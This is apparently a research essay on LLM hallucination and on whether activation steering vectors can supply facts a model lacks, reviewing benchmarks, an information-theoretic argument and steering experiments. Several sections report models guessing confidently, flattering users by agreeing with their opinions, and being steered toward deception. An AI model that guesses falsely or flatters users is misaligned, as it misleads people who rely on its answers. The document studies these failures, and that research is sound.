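A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Usually, the model has failed to produce the right fact and then answered anyway. As with the agent that had no departure board, a habit of abstaining would prevent the false answer, but the model would still need the fact to give the user the right one.

In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separate hallucinations in which the model does not hold the answer in its weights (HK−) from those in which it has the knowledge but still answers wrongly (HK+). They found that HK+ hallucinations were common across models and datasets. Different models also hallucinated on different examples, so training a good detector for a given model requires examples from that model rather than a single list of hard questions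 used for every model.

The more recent *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) makes a similar distinction under different names. A *semantic illusion* is a wrong answer from a model that can answer the same question, or an equivalent one, correctly without further training. The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, which people tend to answer with "two" although they know it was Noah. A *confabulation* is a wrong answer that persists whatever one changes at the time of answering. This definition has to exclude changes that supply the fact, such as writing the answer into the prompt, or almost nothing would count as a confabulation. The term then covers both facts the model never stored and stored facts that no prompt can bring out, so it is broader than an encoding failure.

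Whether a fact is missing or stored but unrecalled matters most when a developer is teaching a model to abstain. Abstaining loses only a lucky guess when the fact is missing, but abstaining too early on a stored fact loses a right answer. The models tested on WikiProfile hardly ever declined to answer, so their recall failures mostly produced false statements. Abstaining whenever direct recall failed would have prevented those statements, but it would also have lost the 40–65% of stored but unrecalled facts that thinking recovers. A better policy is to think first and abstain only if that fails. But the model then has to detect that its first answer is unreliable, which Calderon and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem of self-monitoring. The alternative, thinking at length about every question, uses a lot of compute when only 10–20% of the facts require it.

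*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) judges whether a response is appropriate given the information available. This distinguishes a wrong answer given with suitable doubt from one given with confidence, a difference that marking answers only as right or wrong would hide. One type of question asks for a value that the accompanying document does not contain. Any value the model claims to find there is invented, so these questions isolate its tendency to guess.

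### How much models guess

Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, launched a benchmark called AA-Omniscience that measures knowledge and guessing separately. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as business, law and health. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model gets right. The other measure, as Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it, covers only the questions that the model did not get right:

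hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The net score gives a point for each right answer, takes one away for each wrong answer, and leaves abstentions at zero. With accuracy a and hallucination rate h, it is

net score = a − (1 − a)h

Under this scoring, a model with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average by answering, so it should answer only when p is above one half. On a test with no penalty for mistakes, it should always answer. The firm argues that such tests give developers a reason to build models that guess. When it launched the benchmark in November 2025, all but three of the models it tested were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

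A year later, the leading models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in mid-November, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it did not get right. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had higher accuracy, so ignorance does not explain Astra's rate. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from late October, reports rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its Gemini 4 Argon.

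Gemini 4 Carbon answers 58% of the questions correctly. Claude Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48, which implies an accuracy of about 65%, so it gets more right but also guesses far more. Out of 100 questions, Opus gives about 17 false answers, compared with 5 for Carbon. Argon gives about 2 false answers and 48 correct ones.

Two models can get nearly the same net score with different numbers of right and false answers. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports net scores of 42 for Argon and 43 for GPT-6 Astra on the older version of the benchmark. Argon answered 50% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 15%, compared with 63% and 51% for Astra. Per 100 questions, Argon gave about 7 or 8 false answers and Astra about 19. A user who can easily check an answer might prefer Astra, but someone who will act on it unchecked is safer with Argon.

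The rate can also fall a long way while knowledge barely changes. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that it dropped from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with only a modest gain in accuracy. The lowest rate on its leaderboard at that time was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, so a model does not need to know a lot to abstain.

The hallucination rate is still an imperfect measure of the tendency to guess, because it counts a false fact the model has learned the same as one it makes up. Fixing a learned error means correcting the fact, whereas fixing an invented one means making the model less prone to guess. Asking each question several times would help to separate the two, since a guess is more likely to vary. The rate also depends on which questions are asked. Version 1.1 dropped those that had become too easy, and Argon's rate went from 15% on the old version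 to 4% on the new one, so figures from the two versions should not be compared.

These comparisons are also between different models, so they don't show whether a developer can make one model guess less without losing right answers. Some loss is likely, because a model that stops guessing also loses its lucky guesses. On the older version of the benchmark, Argon's accuracy was 5 points below that of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, an earlier Google model. The scores don't show whether that gap came from lucky guesses, knowledge that Argon lacked, or facts it could have recalled but declined to give.

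## Can a fixed steering vector supply a missing fact?

A standard steering vector is the same for every question, so it seems unlikely to supply a fact about any one of them. This reasoning is mostly right, but it depends on several assumptions that some steering methods violate.

### Steering as a change in prior odds

Bigelow and colleagues explain prompting and steering with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating an initial opinion in the light of evidence. Let c be a concept, such as a narcissistic persona, and c' its absence. The context x contains N examples of the persona answering questions. The odds o(c|x) are the probability of c given the context, divided by the probability of c'. In logarithms, Bayes' rule is a sum:

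log o(c|x) = log [p(c) / p(c')] + log [p(x|c) / p(x|c')]

The first term is the prior log odds, which measures how far the model leans towards the persona before any examples. The second is the evidence, which measures how much more likely the examples are with the persona than without it.

In the persona experiments, every example fits the persona, so if all examples counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to the number of examples, N. Earlier studies of in-context learning found diminishing returns, so Bigelow and colleagues let the nth example add A/n^α to the evidence, with α between 0 and 1. Over N examples this sums to roughly γN^(1−α), where γ = A/(1−α).

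The steering term comes from the linear representation hypothesis. Suppose that an activation h is a sum of nearly perpendicular concept directions, and that the log odds of c equal d·h plus a constant, where d is the direction for c. Steering replaces h with h + m·d, which raises the log odds by m(d·d). This increase does not depend on h, so it is the same for every input, just like a change in the prior. Writing a for d·d and b for the unsteered prior log odds gives

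log o(c|x) = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The logistic function turns the log odds into a probability, p = σ(log o). (One formula in the paper has minus signs inside σ, which conflicts with the paper's definition of the odds.) The researchers estimate a from data because a real steering vector only approximates the concept's direction.

For example, with the invented values b = −4, a = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the evidence equals the square root of the number of examples.

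| Examples | Log odds, no steering | Probability | Log odds, m = 1 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | −2 | 12% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% | 0 | 50% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% | 2 | 88% |
| 36 | 2 | 88% | 4 | 98% |

It takes 16 examples to bring the odds to even without steering, but only 4 with m = 1. With m = 2, the odds are even before the model has seen any examples. Setting the log odds to zero gives the general crossover point:

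N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say a given statement. The researchers varied the number of examples from 0 to 128 and the steering strength across 29 values, and averaged the model's probabilities over 100 random sets of examples. For steering strengths left out of the fit, the formula's predictions for Llama-3.1-8B correlated with the model's behaviour at r = 0.98. The correlation was 0.97 or 0.98 for three other models, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama. It was lower, at 0.87, for personas that were already likely under the model.

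This is a very good fit for a formula with four adjustable parameters, though the test was fairly easy. It left out two or three neighbouring steering strengths at a time, so the formula mostly had to fill gaps between strengths it had already been fitted to. The formula also describes averages, not single replies. It breaks down when steering is too strong, and the probability of the persona's answer then drifts to 50% however many examples the context contains. Steering had no clear effect in one small model, phi-4-mini. Bigelow and colleagues also treated each concept as either present or absent, and made all their vectors by difference of means.

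The main limit for missing facts is that the examples are evidence about which character the model should play, not about the world. Suppose c is the claim that a flight leaves from gate 12. A line from the departure board would raise the odds of c on days when it is true and lower them when it is false. The steering term a·m would raise the odds equally on all days. Steering could therefore make the model as confident in c as the developer liked, but no better at telling whether c is true on a given day.

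Bigelow and colleagues remark that steering cannot change a model's belief in a concept the model does not represent. This leaves open the harder case, in which the model represents the relevant concepts but lacks a fact about them. For example, a model can represent every gate in an airport without having the information about which one is in use today.

### The argument from information

A more general argument does not need the linear representation hypothesis. It has three premises:

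1. The developer fixes the steering vector before the question arrives.
2. The fact is in neither the weights nor the context.
3. The developer built the vector without the fact.

The conclusion is that the steered model's output carries no information about the fact.

Let the random variable F be the fact, such as today's gate. Let W be the weights, C the context, and R the random numbers the program uses to pick each token. Let V be all the developer's steering choices, including the vector, layer, positions and coefficient. W, C, V and R determine the output Y, so Y = g(W, C, V, R) for some function g. We assume that F is independent of W, C, V and R taken together.

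The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, then gives

I(F; Y) ≤ I(F; W, C, V, R) = 0

Here I denotes mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero only when the two are independent. The theorem holds for any function g, so a larger model or a better choice of layer would not change the result.

The words "taken together" matter because the vector and the context can each be independent of the fact and still reveal it when combined. For example, a developer could pick a random number from 0 to 19, add it to the gate number, and subtract 20 if the total is above 20. The developer could then build a vector that encodes the result and put the random number in the prompt. Neither number alone gives any clue to the gate, but a model that has both can work it out by subtraction.

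Real weights and contexts often hold partial information. The model may know, for instance, that the airline usually uses gates 10 to 15. In that case a weaker assumption is enough: once W and C are known, V provides no further information about F, and the random numbers are independent of everything else. The result becomes

I(F; Y) ≤ I(F; W, C)

A steered output therefore cannot contain more information about the fact than the weights and context do. But it can contain more than the unsteered output, because an unsteered model may not use all the information it has. Steering can help a model recall a fact only when some of that information would otherwise go unused.

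A fixed vector can also raise accuracy without adding any information. Suppose the flight leaves from gate 12 on 30% of days. An agent that guesses at random among all 20 gates is right 5% of the time. A vector that makes it always say "gate 12" raises its accuracy to 30%, but the answer is the same every day, so it carries no information about which days the flight leaves from that gate. A rise in accuracy after steering is therefore not enough to show that the vector supplied facts.

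The argument applies to a model whose context is fixed. If steering makes an agent read the departure board, the gate enters its context and the second premise no longer holds. But the fact still comes from the board, which the vector only made the agent more likely to read.

### Vectors built from the answer

A vector can carry a fact that the developer already knows. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) showed this in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, using a small GPT-2 model whose activations have 768 numbers. They chose a target sentence, started from a random vector, and repeatedly adjusted it to make the sentence more probable, without changing the model's weights. They then gave the model only a start-of-text marker and added the vector at a middle layer. The model reproduced sentences of up to 128 tokens almost perfectly, scoring over 99 out of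 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the target. Adding the vector only at the first step was enough. The choice of layer mattered a great deal, and a vector added at the input scored only 34.

Subramani and colleagues suggest that the model already encodes the information needed to produce the sentence. This is plausible for ordinary English, where a model can predict much of a sentence from its beginning. But Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) showed in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* that this can't be the whole explanation for vectors in general. They placed one trained vector in front of a text, where the model reads it like an extra token. Llama-3.1-8B could then reproduce passages of up to 1,568 tokens with over 99% of the tokens right, and it did equally well on fan fiction published after its release. It could also reproduce 792 tokens of randomly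 chosen words, which it could hardly have stored or predicted.

Kuratov and colleagues also give an upper limit on what such a vector can hold. If it has D numbers of B bits each, and the vocabulary has K tokens, then

maximum tokens = D × B / log₂ K

A vector of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each holds 32,768 bits, enough in principle for about 1,931 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256. Naming one gate out of 20 takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. These figures are for vectors that enter at the input, not in a middle layer, so they don't transfer directly to steering. Still, they make it very unlikely that a steering vector is too small to hold a fact. It can't supply a missing fact because nobody put the fact in it.

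A vector made by the usual difference of means can also supply a fact if the prompts used to make it state that fact. In *SAKE*, Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025) used steering to replace facts in GPT2-XL and Llama 2 7B. For each fact, they recorded the model's activations on many sentences that the fact should complete, and again after instructions to repeat the sentence with the new answer in it. Adding the difference between the two averages made the models give the new answer to 85% and 91% of the original prompts, but to only 35% and 41% of paraphrases. The full SAKE method replaces the fixed vector with a map, h' = Ah + b, which matches the spread of the activations as well as their average. It reached 97–98% on original prompts and 82–85% on paraphrases.

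Each of these vectors is useful for only one fact. A push towards "gate 12" would spoil the answer to any other question, so SAKE measures how close the new input is to the sentences used to build the edit, and applies the edit only if they are close enough. A developer with 20 vectors, one for each gate, would still have to know the gate to choose the right vector, and that choice would supply the 4.3 bits.

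A fact supplied by steering can also be hard to override with a prompt. Scialanga and colleagues tested prompts that cast doubt on the new answer or suggested that the old one was right. With a simple difference vector, Llama 2 7B still gave the new answer in 83% and 98% of cases, compared with 0% and 4% when the fact was only in the prompt. We would expect this if steering adds a constant to the log odds, since the constant doesn't depend on what the user says. This resistance would be a problem if the fact changed again and a user tried to correct the model before the vector was updated.

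A vector trained on one example can carry something more general than that example's answer. *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (2026) describes a method for models that take images as well as text. It selects a single example near the edge of what the model knows, where its answers are neither reliably right nor reliably wrong, and trains a vector on it. Adding that vector improved results on images not used in training. The answer to a question about one image rarely helps with another, so the vector must have carried a tendency that helps across images.

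We therefore need to know how a developer made a vector, and behaviour alone may not reveal it. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) shows that many different vectors can have nearly the same effect, because later layers barely respond to some directions. For five traits in two models, adding a random perpendicular direction to a steering vector usually made a negligible difference to its effect. In one case, two vectors for sentiment pointed in largely opposite directions and still gave similar results, though this could also mean that neither had much effect. Checking the third premise requires looking at the data behind the vector, including any answers the developer used to tune its strength.

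### Steering as an aid to recall

Many facts that a model fails to give are in its weights. For these facts the second premise is false, so the information argument does not rule out steering as a remedy. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) proposed this use of steering in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They trained a probe on each of LLaMA-7B's attention heads, which work in parallel within each attention block, to separate true from false answers. They then selected the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and pushed those heads' outputs in the "true" direction. This amounts to adding one constant vector per layer.

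Li and colleagues tested the intervention mainly on TruthfulQA, 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. With LLaMA-7B, the probes were about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers, which they took as a sign that the model encoded true information that its answers left out. On Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA-7B, the intervention raised the score from 32.5% to 65.1%. The score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model cannot score well just by replying "I have no comment". Stronger steering produced more such replies.

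Other results in the same paper suggest that the doubled score overstates how much hidden knowledge was recovered. When Alpaca only had to rank the true answer above the false ones, its accuracy rose from 27.8% to 31.9%. Much of the gain in written answers may therefore have come from a change in how the model answers, such as repeating fewer popular myths or making fewer claims. On two sets of ordinary factual questions, LLaMA-7B's accuracy at choosing between the true answer and a plausible false one rose from 46.6% to 51.3% (Natural Questions) and from 89.6% to 91.1% (TriviaQA). These improvements are real, but the tests measure recognition, which is easier than recall.

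Later work has been less encouraging. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model along directions that separate true from false statements. For each of 1,024 factual questions, they measured the log probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Directions for particular kinds of truth raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which multiplies the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by only about 1.05. A direction for truth in general lowered it by 0.07.

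The effect also depended on which answer the model already favoured. Steering did almost nothing when the model preferred the wrong answer. When the model was most confident of the right one, the more specific directions widened the gap between the two by about 0.10, by making the wrong answer less probable while the probability of the right one stayed the same. Ying and colleagues conclude that steering strengthens correct knowledge the model already has and does not turn wrong answers into right ones. They tested one strength on one model, so a better vector might do more, but this pattern is the opposite of what we should see from an aid to recall, which should help most when the model prefers the wrong answer.

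*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of steering activations in Llama-3-8B. On question answering, the unsteered model scored 0.590, the steered versions scored between 0.520 and 0.590, and an instruction alone scored 0.625. Each figure has a margin of about 0.07, so none of these differences is secure. The best vector raised the score for expressing a requested emotion from 0.043 to 0.527, so the lack of improvement on question answering was not simply due to weak vectors.

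Steering may do better when it changes how a model searches for an answer. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) examines models that write out their reasoning and sometimes abandon an answer to try again. One test used wrong answers to questions that the model had answered correctly at another point or in another run. Steering towards lower confidence made the model recover the right answer slightly more often, probably because it re-examined the wrong one. Steering towards higher confidence made it do so less often.

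This route fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that thinking recovers facts the model has encoded much more often than facts it hasn't. A vector that makes a model reconsider could help it recall a fact without containing any information about that fact. The failure would then be dispositional as well as informational. A direct test would sort questions by whether the model encodes the answer and steer on both groups. If steering aids recall, the gains should be mostly among encoded facts. Neither Li and colleagues nor Ying and colleagues sorted their questions this way, so their results can't distinguish recall from better guessing.

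Steering can also influence which of two available facts a model uses. *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2024) studies cases where a document contradicts knowledge stored in the model's weights. Its method adds features associated with using stored knowledge and removes those associated with using the document, or the reverse. Both answers are present before steering, so the vector only has to favour one source. It can't identify which source is right for a particular question, and a developer who always steers towards stored knowledge will bring back outdated facts along with correct ones.

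### Vectors that depend on the question

Some newer methods drop the first premise and adjust the steering to each input. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) criticises inference-time intervention for applying the same strength to every answer, which can spoil correct ones. Its method sets the strength case by case and does not steer answers that appear correct. This could improve accuracy considerably, especially when steering helps on some questions and hurts on others.

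The information argument still applies to this method. It calculates the strength from the model's activations, which come from the weights and the context, so the adjusted vector adds no information about the fact beyond what those already contain. In the notation above, V is now a function of W and C, together with settings that the developer chose without the fact, so the bound I(F; Y) ≤ I(F; W, C) still holds. The argument holds whenever the fact is absent from whatever produces the vector, even if the vector is not fixed in advance.

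SAKE's map also responds to the input, since Ah + b depends on h. It delivers new facts because its developers built A and b from prompts that state the new answer. A successor method in *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) intervenes across a range of middle and late layers instead of only at the last, but it also learns its maps from activations on prompts for the old fact and the new one.

A system could also look up the gate in an airline's database when the question arrives and build a vector from the result. The steered model would then have the right gate even if its developer never knew it, but the fact would have come from the database. Once the system has retrieved the gate, writing it into the prompt is much simpler than turning it into a vector.

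## What steering has repaired in experiments, and what it has not

A fixed vector can change how inclined a model is to behave in some way, but it can't supply a fact that nobody built into it. Steering should therefore work well on traits and badly on behaviour that depends on knowledge. Bas and Novak (2025) report roughly this pattern in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (since retitled *What Can We Actually Steer?*).

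### Traits, personas and public figures

The experiment covered 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. They fell into five categories: personality traits, such as extraversion and neuroticism; misalignment traits, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear); persona archetypes, such as pirates and vegans; public figures, such as Marie Curie; and styles, such as writing in capital letters.

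For each behaviour, Bas and Novak wrote five prompts meant to bring it out and five meant to bring out the opposite or something neutral, and combined each with 20 questions. They used the difference between the two sets' mean activations at layer 15 as the steering vector. For comparison, they told the model what to be in a prompt beginning "You are". GPT-4.1 rated how strongly each reply showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100.

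| Category | Steering | Prompting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 | +2.9 |
| Misalignment traits | 71.3 | 69.4 | +1.9 |
| Persona archetypes | 67.1 | 88.7 | −21.6 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 | −37.7 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering adjusts dispositions and does not inject knowledge. The theory predicts this, but their experiment tests it only weakly. The same model scored 89.1 when prompted to act as a public figure, so its weights already held the knowledge it needed. Steering may have failed to bring that knowledge out, but nobody tested whether it could supply a fact the model lacked. The judge also rated resemblance without checking biographical facts, so a low score for Marie Curie could mean false statements about radium, the wrong manner, or garbled text.

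Behaviours that require no knowledge can also be hard to steer. Steering often did worse than prompting at producing capital letters, though it handled double spacing well. The ranking of the categories also changed between comparisons. When Bas and Novak varied the steering strength from 1 to 20, persona archetypes and style cues reached the highest peak scores, while personality and misalignment traits peaked lower and faded sooner. Only public figures did badly in both comparisons. All the vectors acted at layer 15, and some behaviours may respond better at another layer.

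Steering also damaged the replies. Their average relevance to the question was 44.0 out of 100, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models, and coherence fell from about 88 to 49.3. A reply can therefore score very well on neuroticism without addressing the user's question. As steering gets stronger, the trait score rises and then falls, while relevance and coherence only fall.

All these vectors pushed towards a behaviour, so none of the results is a repair. Steering raised the hallucination score by more than 60 points compared with prompting, which shows that a vector can change the tendency to make things up. Steering in the opposite direction might reduce it. But that would be useful only if the model remained willing to state true facts, and the scores for adding a trait don't measure this.

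### Medical questions the model can usually answer

Steering can fail to correct an error even when the model has the knowledge it needs. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer each of 10,178 multiple-choice medical exam questions ten times, with enough randomness that its answers could vary. If at least six of the ten answers to a question were right, Liu labelled the wrong ones "overthinking", and these made up 31% of all wrong answers. An answer can meet this definition without overthinking having caused the error, since a model with a 70% chance of answering a question correctly will be wrong three times in ten on average.

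A probe on the activations at the end of the reply could tell overthinking errors from correct answers 81.5% of the time. Liu then tried to use this signal to correct answers to 1,273 new questions, testing 29 steering configurations. These included vectors built from differences of means, from probe weights and from activations at the end of the prompt, as well as steering at several layers at once. None produced a reliable gain. The largest gain was 1.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

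| Intervention | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vector chosen for the type of error detected | −0.2 |
| One vector shared by all types of error | −12.1 |
| Removing the overthinking direction | −3.6 |
| Best of ten changes to the prompt | +0.6 |
| Small trained network that adjusts each activation | +2.8 |
| Majority vote over ten answers | +7.4 |

The vectors did change the model's behaviour. The vector in the top row corrected 32% of the wrong answers but made 17.4% of the right ones wrong. Since the model was right about 65% of the time before steering, the gains and losses each came to about 11% of all questions and cancelled out.

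Voting succeeds partly because of how overthinking is defined. If at least six of ten answers are right, a vote among them has to pick the right one. The overall gain of 7.4 points on new questions is real, though, and shows that the model could do better than it did on a single attempt. Voting takes ten times as much computation, and it ran with more randomness than the steering tests. With little randomness, the model already gets most overthinking questions right, so steering had fewer such errors to correct. The difference in randomness can't fully explain why steering did worse than voting, because steering lowered accuracy by 6.7 points in a smaller test with matching randomness.

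Prompting did no better than steering, and asking the model to criticise and revise its own answer lowered its score by 5.9 points. These errors therefore look more like unreliable skill than a bad habit. The model can produce the right answer, but nobody has found a change to its tendencies that makes it do so consistently. Voting across several attempts makes the system more reliable but does not improve the individual attempts.

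Liu attributes the failure of steering to overlap between the overthinking direction and directions the model needs for answering correctly. To measure overlap, Liu computed a vector for each of three types of error (overthinking, false medical facts and faulty logic) and averaged them to get a shared direction. Each vector v then splits into a part along the shared direction and a remainder r perpendicular to it:

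specificity ratio = |r|² / |v|²

Suppose the shared direction is (1, 0) and v is (0.94, 0.34). The remainder is (0, 0.34), so the ratio of its squared length to v's is about 0.12, which is close to the value for overthinking. About 88% of the overthinking vector's squared length therefore lies along a general direction between wrong and right answers. Removing the overthinking direction from the activations lowered the score by 3.6 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference on average. This supports the idea that the model uses the direction, but it doesn't show what for.

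As a control, Liu used the same code to steer refusal on 50 borderline requests. The model refused 4 without steering and up to 9 with it, and every change was in the intended direction. Steering towards compliance had no clear effect. This shows that the code worked, but the effect was small, and it came from steering at later layers, and mostly with greater strength, than in the medical tests.

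The refusal direction had a specificity ratio of 0.999. Liu suggests this may explain why refusal is steerable and overthinking is not, but treats the idea as a hypothesis because it rests on only two cases. But the shared direction came from medical errors, and in 4,096 dimensions almost any unrelated direction will be nearly perpendicular to it. A random vector would have an average ratio of 1 − 1/4,096, or about 0.9998, and there is no reason to expect one to steer anything usefully. A high ratio therefore can't show that steering will work, although a low one may warn of side effects.

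The small trained network did slightly better than any fixed vector. It adds a push f(h) to each activation h, so the push varies with the activation. Liu trained it to move overthinking activations towards the average for correct answers while barely moving those that were already correct. It corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 2.8 points that would arise by chance about one time in 40. The result needs repeating, because the unsteered model's accuracy varied between 64.0% and 67.4% from run to run, but it suggests that an adaptive push can use information in the activation that a fixed push can't.

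The signal was more useful for deciding when not to answer. Keeping only the 60% of answers that a probe rated most likely to be correct raised accuracy by 5.5 points to 72.3%. This withholds some wrong answers but doesn't correct any.

### Missed emergencies

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, looked for a similar gap by giving 400 messages and notes about patients to Qwen 2.5 7B. Of these, 144 described a hazard such as an overdose or a harmful drug interaction. The model flagged 65 of the hazards, a sensitivity of 0.451. Yet a probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen hazard scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

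To make the steering vector, they subtracted the average activation for missed hazards from the average for detected ones.

| Direction and strength | Missed hazards corrected (of 79) | Detected hazards lost (of 65) |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector, strength 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Steering vector, strength 10 | 19 | 4 |
| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 | 9 |

Steering at strength 10 appears to help, although it leaves 60 of the 79 missed hazards uncorrected. Basu and colleagues don't report how many new false alarms the vector caused among the 256 harmless cases, so the improvement could come from the model raising the alarm more often in general.

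Other interventions did worse. One used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features. It found 3,695 features associated with hazards, but turning up the top 20 changed no outcomes. Another used Steerling-8B, a model that passes its computation through thousands of named medical concepts. Surprisingly, the best of five settings switched the hazard concepts off. It corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but made the model miss 25 of the 47 it had detected. Changing random concepts worked about as well.

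Basu and colleagues describe a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its behavior, but they calculated it by subtracting a sensitivity from an AUROC, which measure different things. The probe got 96% of cases right and the model about 70%, which is a gap of about 26 points.

Even this smaller gap may be exaggerated. The program that checked whether the model had flagged a hazard searched for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed replies such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better program raised the measured sensitivity from 0.451 to 0.729, so the model had in fact flagged about 40 of the 79 "missed" hazards. Some of the 19 corrections may therefore be only changes of wording.

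It is also uncertain whether the probe was detecting knowledge of danger. It reached an AUROC of 0.96 at the first layer, before the network had done much processing. Physicians had written 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patient records. A classifier that only told the two sources apart would have an AUROC of about 0.83. Part of the probe's success could therefore come from the style of the text. If so, the model may have had less medical understanding for steering to draw on than the probe's AUROC suggests.

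### Steering against flattery

Sycophancy is a better candidate for repair by steering, because a missing fact is often not the reason a model flatters its users. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on both sides of 25 topics. The prompt cast the model as a friend in casual conversation, stated an opinion and asked whether the model agreed. On seven topics, such as whether cats or dogs are better, the model usually agreed with whichever opinion the prompt stated, at an average rate of 93%.

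Asking about both sides prevents the common mistake of reading a model's preference as flattery. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies and disagreed about as often with the claim that movies are better, so it had a preference for books.

Buchan made the steering vector by subtracting the average activation before agreement from the average before disagreement. At the main strength tested, it cut sycophantic agreement by 89%. It also cut agreement with true statements by 14–20%, depending on which statements the average includes. The model became less likely to affirm that the Earth is round and that vaccines do not cause autism.

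This side effect arises because the examples used to make the vector differed in whether the model agreed, so the vector mainly points from "yes" to "no". It pushes the model equally hard toward disagreement whether the user says that the Earth is flat or that it is round. The damage shows only when the user says it is round, because the model hardly agreed that it was flat to begin with. A test that included only false statements would have missed the side effect.

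In the model's activations, sycophantic and factual agreement varied along largely different directions, with an overlap of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.32 for random splits of the same data. But the steering vector had nearly equal components in both sets of directions, so it could not favour one over the other. A vector made by contrasting sycophantic with factual agreement might do better.

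The reason flattery fell so much further than factual agreement is less obvious, since both started above 90%. Buchan thinks the difference comes from how a reply unfolds after the push. A simpler possibility, under the log-odds model, is that the two groups started much further apart than their averages indicate. A push that takes agreement from 93% to 9% lowers the log odds by about 4.9, which would take 96% to 15% but 99.9% only to 88%. With 20 trials per statement, an experiment can't distinguish a tendency of 99% from one of 99.99%. The language model's tendency to agree that the Earth is round could therefore be much stronger than its tendency to agree that the user's favourite pet is the best one.

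Changing the prompt repaired the failure with fewer side effects than steering. Sycophantic agreement fell from 93% to 5% when the prompt no longer cast the model as a friend, and to 2% when the prompt asked for an expert's honest assessment. Under the neutral prompt, applying the same vector at half its main strength mostly did harm, because there was almost no sycophancy left to remove. It reduced agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%. The effect of steering also depends on the model. In Mistral-7B, steering lowered sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%.

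### Predicting whether a vector will work

Developers cannot predict which behaviours will respond to steering from how different the positive and negative examples are. Across the 50 behaviours Bas and Novak tested, the correlation between this difference and the steered trait score was −0.045, effectively zero.

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes a more successful test called the Linear Accessibility Profile. It uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring matrix to an earlier layer to see which token the model would choose if it stopped there. The main measure is the share of prompts for which the correct token ranks first, and it requires no training.

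To test the measure, Billa used 24 sets of prompts, each with two possible answers, on five models with up to 8 billion parameters. For each set, Billa used a difference of means to compute a vector towards one answer, added it to prompts with the other answer, and measured how much the first answer's probability rose. A set's highest accessibility at any layer predicted its largest rise, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. In Llama-8B, steering raised the probability of a target continent by 0.77. For questions about odd and even numbers, where accessibility was low, the change was typically below 0.01.

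The explanation is that the scoring step is roughly additive:

scores(h + d) ≈ scores(h) + scores(d)

Adding a vector d to an activation should make the target token more likely if the scoring matrix, applied to d alone, gives that token a high score. An accurate probe does not guarantee that steering will work. In Gemma-2-2B, probes classified concepts with over 93% accuracy at every layer tested, but steering at early layers had no effect. Billa distinguishes three cases. If the model does not represent the concept at a layer, no steering there can help. If it represents the concept in a form that the scoring matrix can't map to the target token, a more complex method might work. If the matrix can map it, a difference of means should be enough.

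The correlations are high partly because many concepts had accessibility near zero, and steering predictably did nothing for them. Without those concepts, the correlation falls to about 0.5 in two small models but stays above 0.8 in three others. All the answers were single tokens, so the test may be less useful for traits that show only over a whole reply.

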